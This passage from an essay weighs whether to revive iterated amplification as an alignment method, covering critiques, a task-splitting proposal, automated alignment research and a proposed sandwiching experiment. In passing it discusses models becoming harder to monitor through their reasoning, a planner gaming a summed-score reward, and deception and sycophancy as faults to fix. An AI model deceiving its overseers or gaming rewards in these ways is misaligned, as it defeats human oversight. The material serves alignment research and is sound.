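The reader who asked the question in 2024 also offered a reason not to give up. Ought had concentrated on pieces of work that a person could finish quickly, which iterated amplification does not require, so Ought's disappointing results do not settle whether the general plan works. This is correct, and the results were too weak to show that even the narrow version had failed.

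Relaxing the time limit makes questions easier to divide but makes the helpers harder to imitate and check. OpenAI's toy experiments of 2018 queried the program that stood in for a person up to 24,000 times. If a realistic task needed 20,000 human consultations, they would take 5,000 hours at fifteen minutes each, or 160,000 hours (about 80 years of full-time work) at eight hours each. Longer sessions also leave more of the reasoning inside one helper's head, where nobody can inspect it.

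Iterated amplification now takes less human effort because language models can do much of the work of dividing problems into smaller questions, as well as answering them. They still divide some problems badly unless people give them hints.

Supporters of a revival can also point out that the problem iterated amplification was meant to solve is still unsolved. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, is more optimistic about alignment than he has ever been. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that simple changes to training made Anthropic's models behave much better during 2025. But he calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which lack a clear test of success, but made little progress.

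This report supports the need for a new method more than it supports amplification, because Leike's team was already working on scalable oversight, which includes amplification. His best guess about the cause is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has reliable labels do not benefit from reasoning. That would also weaken the case for a revival, since amplification has nothing to distill if a model's considered answer is no better than its first one. But these tasks may be unrepresentative, because people can most easily label questions they can answer without much thought.

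Another argument for revival is that work people can check one step at a time becomes more valuable as models' own reasoning becomes harder to monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to oversee by reading its reasoning. The argument applies to amplification but not to distillation, which discards the steps. It therefore favors systems that keep their steps, as Ought proposed in 2022, or a version of the loop in which people regularly compare the distilled model's answers with freshly worked trees.

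### Whether an imitator can keep learning

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns the way brains do, thinks reviving iterated amplification would be wasted effort. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he calls the whole line of research a dead end. He expects the systems it produces to matter no more to the danger from superintelligence, or to solving that danger, than internet search engines do.

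His main reason concerns distillation by imitation. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, distinguishes knowing things from being able to learn them. He had earlier put the point to Wyeth with a chess example. A program plays itself, adjusting its weights, until it reaches a rating of about 2,500, which is grandmaster level. Engineers train a second model on the full record of that improvement, then freeze the second model's weights. Byrnes asked whether the frozen model could continue improving to 3,500, far beyond any human player. He is confident that it could not, because it would have to reproduce, in its temporary activity alone, what the first program achieved by changing its weights over millions of games.

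He thinks people learn more like the first program. Someone who spends months on an unfamiliar field comes to think with new concepts. A model that imitates this person may capture what they know today, and perhaps what they could work out in a few minutes, but not their ability to become an expert. Byrnes told Wyeth that even one round of distillation would therefore be a "giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities".

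A commenter objected that a model can write notes to itself and read them later, much as the helpers in factored cognition were supposed to do. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment, which nobody has tried in practice, about a model whose training data contains no linear algebra. Engineers give the model several linear algebra textbooks but do not change its weights. Byrnes argued that a sentence about eigenvectors makes sense only to a reader who already understands matrices, and that the model has to make sense of everything afresh each time it produces a token, so its own notes would have the same limitation as the textbooks. The commenter replied that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, and that automating AI research may not require many new concepts on that scale.

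The argument is decisive only against a model that stays frozen, and iterated amplification trains a new model every round. If an assisted team works out part of a new idea, distillation puts that part into the next model's weights, and the next team starts from there. Byrnes would say that the learning then comes from the training loop rather than from imitation. He also believes that no closed loop of language models can invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights. His case against iterated amplification depends on this belief rather than on the chess argument, and he defends the belief much less fully. When a reader cited a recent system that had succeeded at mathematics, Byrnes noted that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and declined to argue further.

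The evidence so far is mildly in his favor. In the self-distillation experiments of 2026, repeated training mostly taught models to solve faster the problems they could already solve by thinking longer. But those experiments used a single model on contest mathematics, with no person who could learn between rounds and no tree of helpers to share the work.

Engineers could add another way of learning, such as reinforcement learning, but Byrnes points out that this would weaken the argument for safety. If a model learns to play Pac-Man by copying people who are kind to the ghosts, and engineers then train it to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth would rather models imitate people more faithfully and for longer, including how they learn. His plan assumes that this will become possible. If it does not, developers face the same conflict as in 2018 between copying people closely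 and keeping up with systems that are not trained to copy them closely.

Some evidence suggests that repeated imitation is at least stable. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models one of seven traits, including misanthropy and a mystical optimism, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. The traits usually persisted or faded. They grew reliably only when the same model kept training on preferences between answers, not when each round began with a fresh copy. This favors starting from a fresh model each round over training one continuously. The result is less reassuring about good intentions, because those have to persist and some traits faded. The experiment also had no amplification between rounds, so it does not show what happens when each model is more capable than the last.

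Byrnes does want to keep one idea from Christiano's early work, which is that an AI system should judge its plans by whether its present supervisor would approve of them. The system would then rate a plan to deceive the supervisor badly, even if the supervisor would be pleased once deceived. It would need a learned stand-in for the supervisor, who cannot review billions of plans and may not understand the technical ones. Iterated amplification was supposed to provide that stand-in. Byrnes looks instead to human pride, which can keep someone honest because a person they admire would disapprove of a lie, but he says he has no plan for building an AI version.

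### What the companies' choice of method shows

Wei Dai asked whether AI companies rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because language models, even after training on nearly everything people have written, reason too poorly for amplification to improve them much. If so, he wanted to know whether the problem is in today's models, in human reasoning (in which case HCH would never have worked), or in reasoning itself.

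One reply attributed the problem both to today's models and to the limits of reasoning. No amount of reasoning makes up for missing evidence, and gathering that evidence often takes far less effort. For example, small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until a long-range weather forecast is useless, no matter how many helpers work on it. HCH's endless tree of people has the same weakness unless its members can run experiments.

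The same participant argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already includes much of amplification, because a model takes a long time to solve a problem and then trains to solve it faster. Another participant added that this works only if the model starts with a good sense of which approaches to try. Checkable examples from mathematics and programming can supply that sense up to roughly human level and somewhat beyond.

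The reply is partly right, since this training does make a model succeed more often on its first attempt, though it usually doesn't make the model faster. But an automatic checker determines which reasoning the model keeps, so the resemblance does not show that human judgment can direct the improvement.

Two experiments bear on whether a model's gains build on one another. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), a small model attempted a fixed set of planning problems, and the next version trained only on the successful attempts. The fifth generation solved more than twice as many problems as the original in every area tested, and found much longer plans. In *RLPE* (2026), models wrote prompts for other tasks, then revised the prompts after reading records of how they had performed. No model gained more than three points on any benchmark by revising its own prompts,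 except an untrained one whose first attempts at planning had been weak.

The experiments differ too much to compare directly, since one retrained a model five times and the other allowed a single revision. But they fit the view that gains accumulate most easily when something outside the model removes its mistakes. According to the planning study, if users do this indirectly, by sharing the outputs they like, later models learn from a hidden reward that developers may be unable to control.

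The companies' choice is therefore good evidence that automatic checks are the cheaper option wherever they exist. It provides little evidence about tasks without such checks, which are the tasks amplification was proposed for.

### Letting a model do the splitting

In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose reviving decomposition. They think people cannot divide complex tasks well enough, so they would train a superhuman model, the planner, to divide them into parts that human-level judgment can handle.

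1. The planner splits a hard task into subtasks.
2. A separate AI system of about human ability, which developers keep in line with people's current values, solves each subtask and scores the solution.
3. The planner combines the partial solutions.
4. A program checks whether the complete solution is correct.
5. The planner's reward is the program's score plus the sum of the subtask scores.

Developers would regularly retrain the human-level system on new human feedback, so that the planner's training followed changes in what people want.

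The proposal depends on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalization, the hypothesis that acceptable parts will produce an acceptable whole. They illustrate how it could fail with the example of an AI agent that books a restaurant for a group. Asking each guest for their favorites, finding one that suits everyone and reserving a table are all harmless subtasks. An agent that does them in that order makes one booking, but if it reserves a table at every favorite before looking for an overlap, it makes twelve bookings for three guests who each named four favorites.

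In the 2018 plan, a person combined the answers and could have noticed this. Here the planner combines them, and it may be far more capable than anyone checking it. Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how it can combine parts, keeping the subtasks large enough that combining them takes little logic, and having the human-level system judge a summary of the whole. These measures might catch the twelve bookings, but a summary can leave out the interaction that causes the harm.

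The reward also favors splitting tasks into many trivial parts, because it adds up the subtask scores. Suppose each subtask is worth one point, and so is a correct final answer. A planner that splits a task into ten trivial parts gets ten points even if the final answer is wrong, while a planner that uses three substantial parts and gets the answer right receives only four. Averaging the scores would remove this incentive. It is harder to fix the method's reliance on a program that can tell whether the complete solution is correct. No such program exists for economic policy or alignment research, so the framework is best suited to tasks where a computer can check the results but not the side effects.

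Mai and colleagues offer a roadmap and report no experiments. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) is a more modest revival. It breaks a large task into a tree of small decisions, so that a user who is not an expert only has to choose or rank options at each point, and it carries these preferences into later decisions. This helps people say what they want, but they also need help judging whether a result is correct, which the 2018 plan was meant to provide.

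### Automated alignment research

Leike would instead spend the effort on the Superalignment team's plan, which he still favors. The plan is to build a trustworthy AI system that does alignment research as well as people do. He argues that people could check its work because alignment research is their own field. Alignment research is a fuzzy task, but Leike thinks researchers can often measure progress on it, for instance by how much of the gap between weak and ideal supervision a new method closes.

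In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported how far this can already go in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. An agent proposed a remedy, described it in a short paper, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received scores on several benchmarks. The agents shared their results and built on one another's code. The overall score was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a remedy that closed 80 percent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero.

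The best remedies reduced all ten faults on tests the agents had never seen, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for fixing seven of the faults from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents outperformed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

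This is amplification in a loose sense, since several copies of a model with shared notes and plenty of time achieve more than one copy answering immediately. But nobody breaks a question into parts that a person can judge. Remedies are judged by their benchmark scores, much as answers are checked against a key in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The work also lacks the training step that would make amplification iterative. The agents may not train the small models on the agents' own outputs or on those of any stronger model, and the agents do not learn from what they find. The short papers make the work readable, but a remedy can succeed without any person approving the reasoning behind it.

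Chen and colleagues chose these faults because success is measurable, and they name scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge as alignment problems where it is not. A commenter on Leike's essay explained that the difference matters because human science corrects itself partly through different groups making different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Small judgments, such as which result looks worth pursuing, also run throughout a research project, so nobody can set them aside for special checking. An automated researcher working on oversight without a benchmark would thus need the kind of supervision it was trying to invent. Such a researcher might still help revive amplification by running the many trials needed to find good ways of dividing questions.

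### An experiment that could decide the question

The most informative test of a revival would measure whether non-experts with an amplified assistant's help can match experts on questions that no program can grade, and whether that help improves over several rounds of distillation. Mai and colleagues suggest part of this test for their own method. Non-experts would give feedback on pieces of a task that only experts can judge as a whole. This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

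The questions should come from a field where experts disagree at first but mostly come to agree after long study, such as whether the evidence in a set of clinical trials supports a treatment. Leike's guess about fuzzy tasks is a reason to check first whether experts do better with two days than with ten minutes. If they don't, the question should be dropped, because more time to reason doesn't improve the answers. A separate panel of experts would grade the answers without knowing who had produced them, and its grades would not be used in training.

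| Who answers | Help from the model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | None | Gives the starting point |
| Non-experts | The model answers the whole question, with extra time and repeated attempts | Shows what computation achieves without splitting |
| Non-experts | The model splits the question among copies of itself, and engineers distill the results each round | Tests iterated amplification |
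| Experts | The model answers the whole question, with extra time and repeated attempts | Sets the standard to reach |

The three assisted groups should use the same total computation, including what the third group spends on training.

A single round would not be enough, because a loop that will soon stall can look much like one that will keep improving. Suppose the model starts with an error rate of 40 percent, and amplification removes a fifth of the errors each round. If distillation then adds two percentage points of new errors, the rate falls to 34 percent after one round and 20 percent after five, and eventually approaches 10 percent. If distillation adds six points, the rate falls to 38 percent after one round and 33 percent after five, and never gets below 30 percent.

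The experiment could also test safety, which studies of capability usually leave out. Researchers could give the first model a mild fault, such as a habit of agreeing with the user, and measure whether the fault grows or fades over the rounds. They could also include a few questions that lead to a convincing wrong answer when broken down in the natural way, as in the obfuscated arguments of 2020, and see whether the non-experts notice the error.

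If the third group approached the experts' accuracy, beat the second group and was still improving after five rounds, the case for revival would be strong. If the second group did as well as the third, splitting would have added nothing. If the gain appeared in the first round and then stopped, that would favor using amplification to help people judge answers, without the repeated training. Even success would not show that the plan works on the questions it was meant for, which nobody can grade, because the test requires answers that experts can grade.

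The test could be affordable even with expert time included. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours from each of 28 people would cost $33,600. The grading panel and repeated training would add to that.
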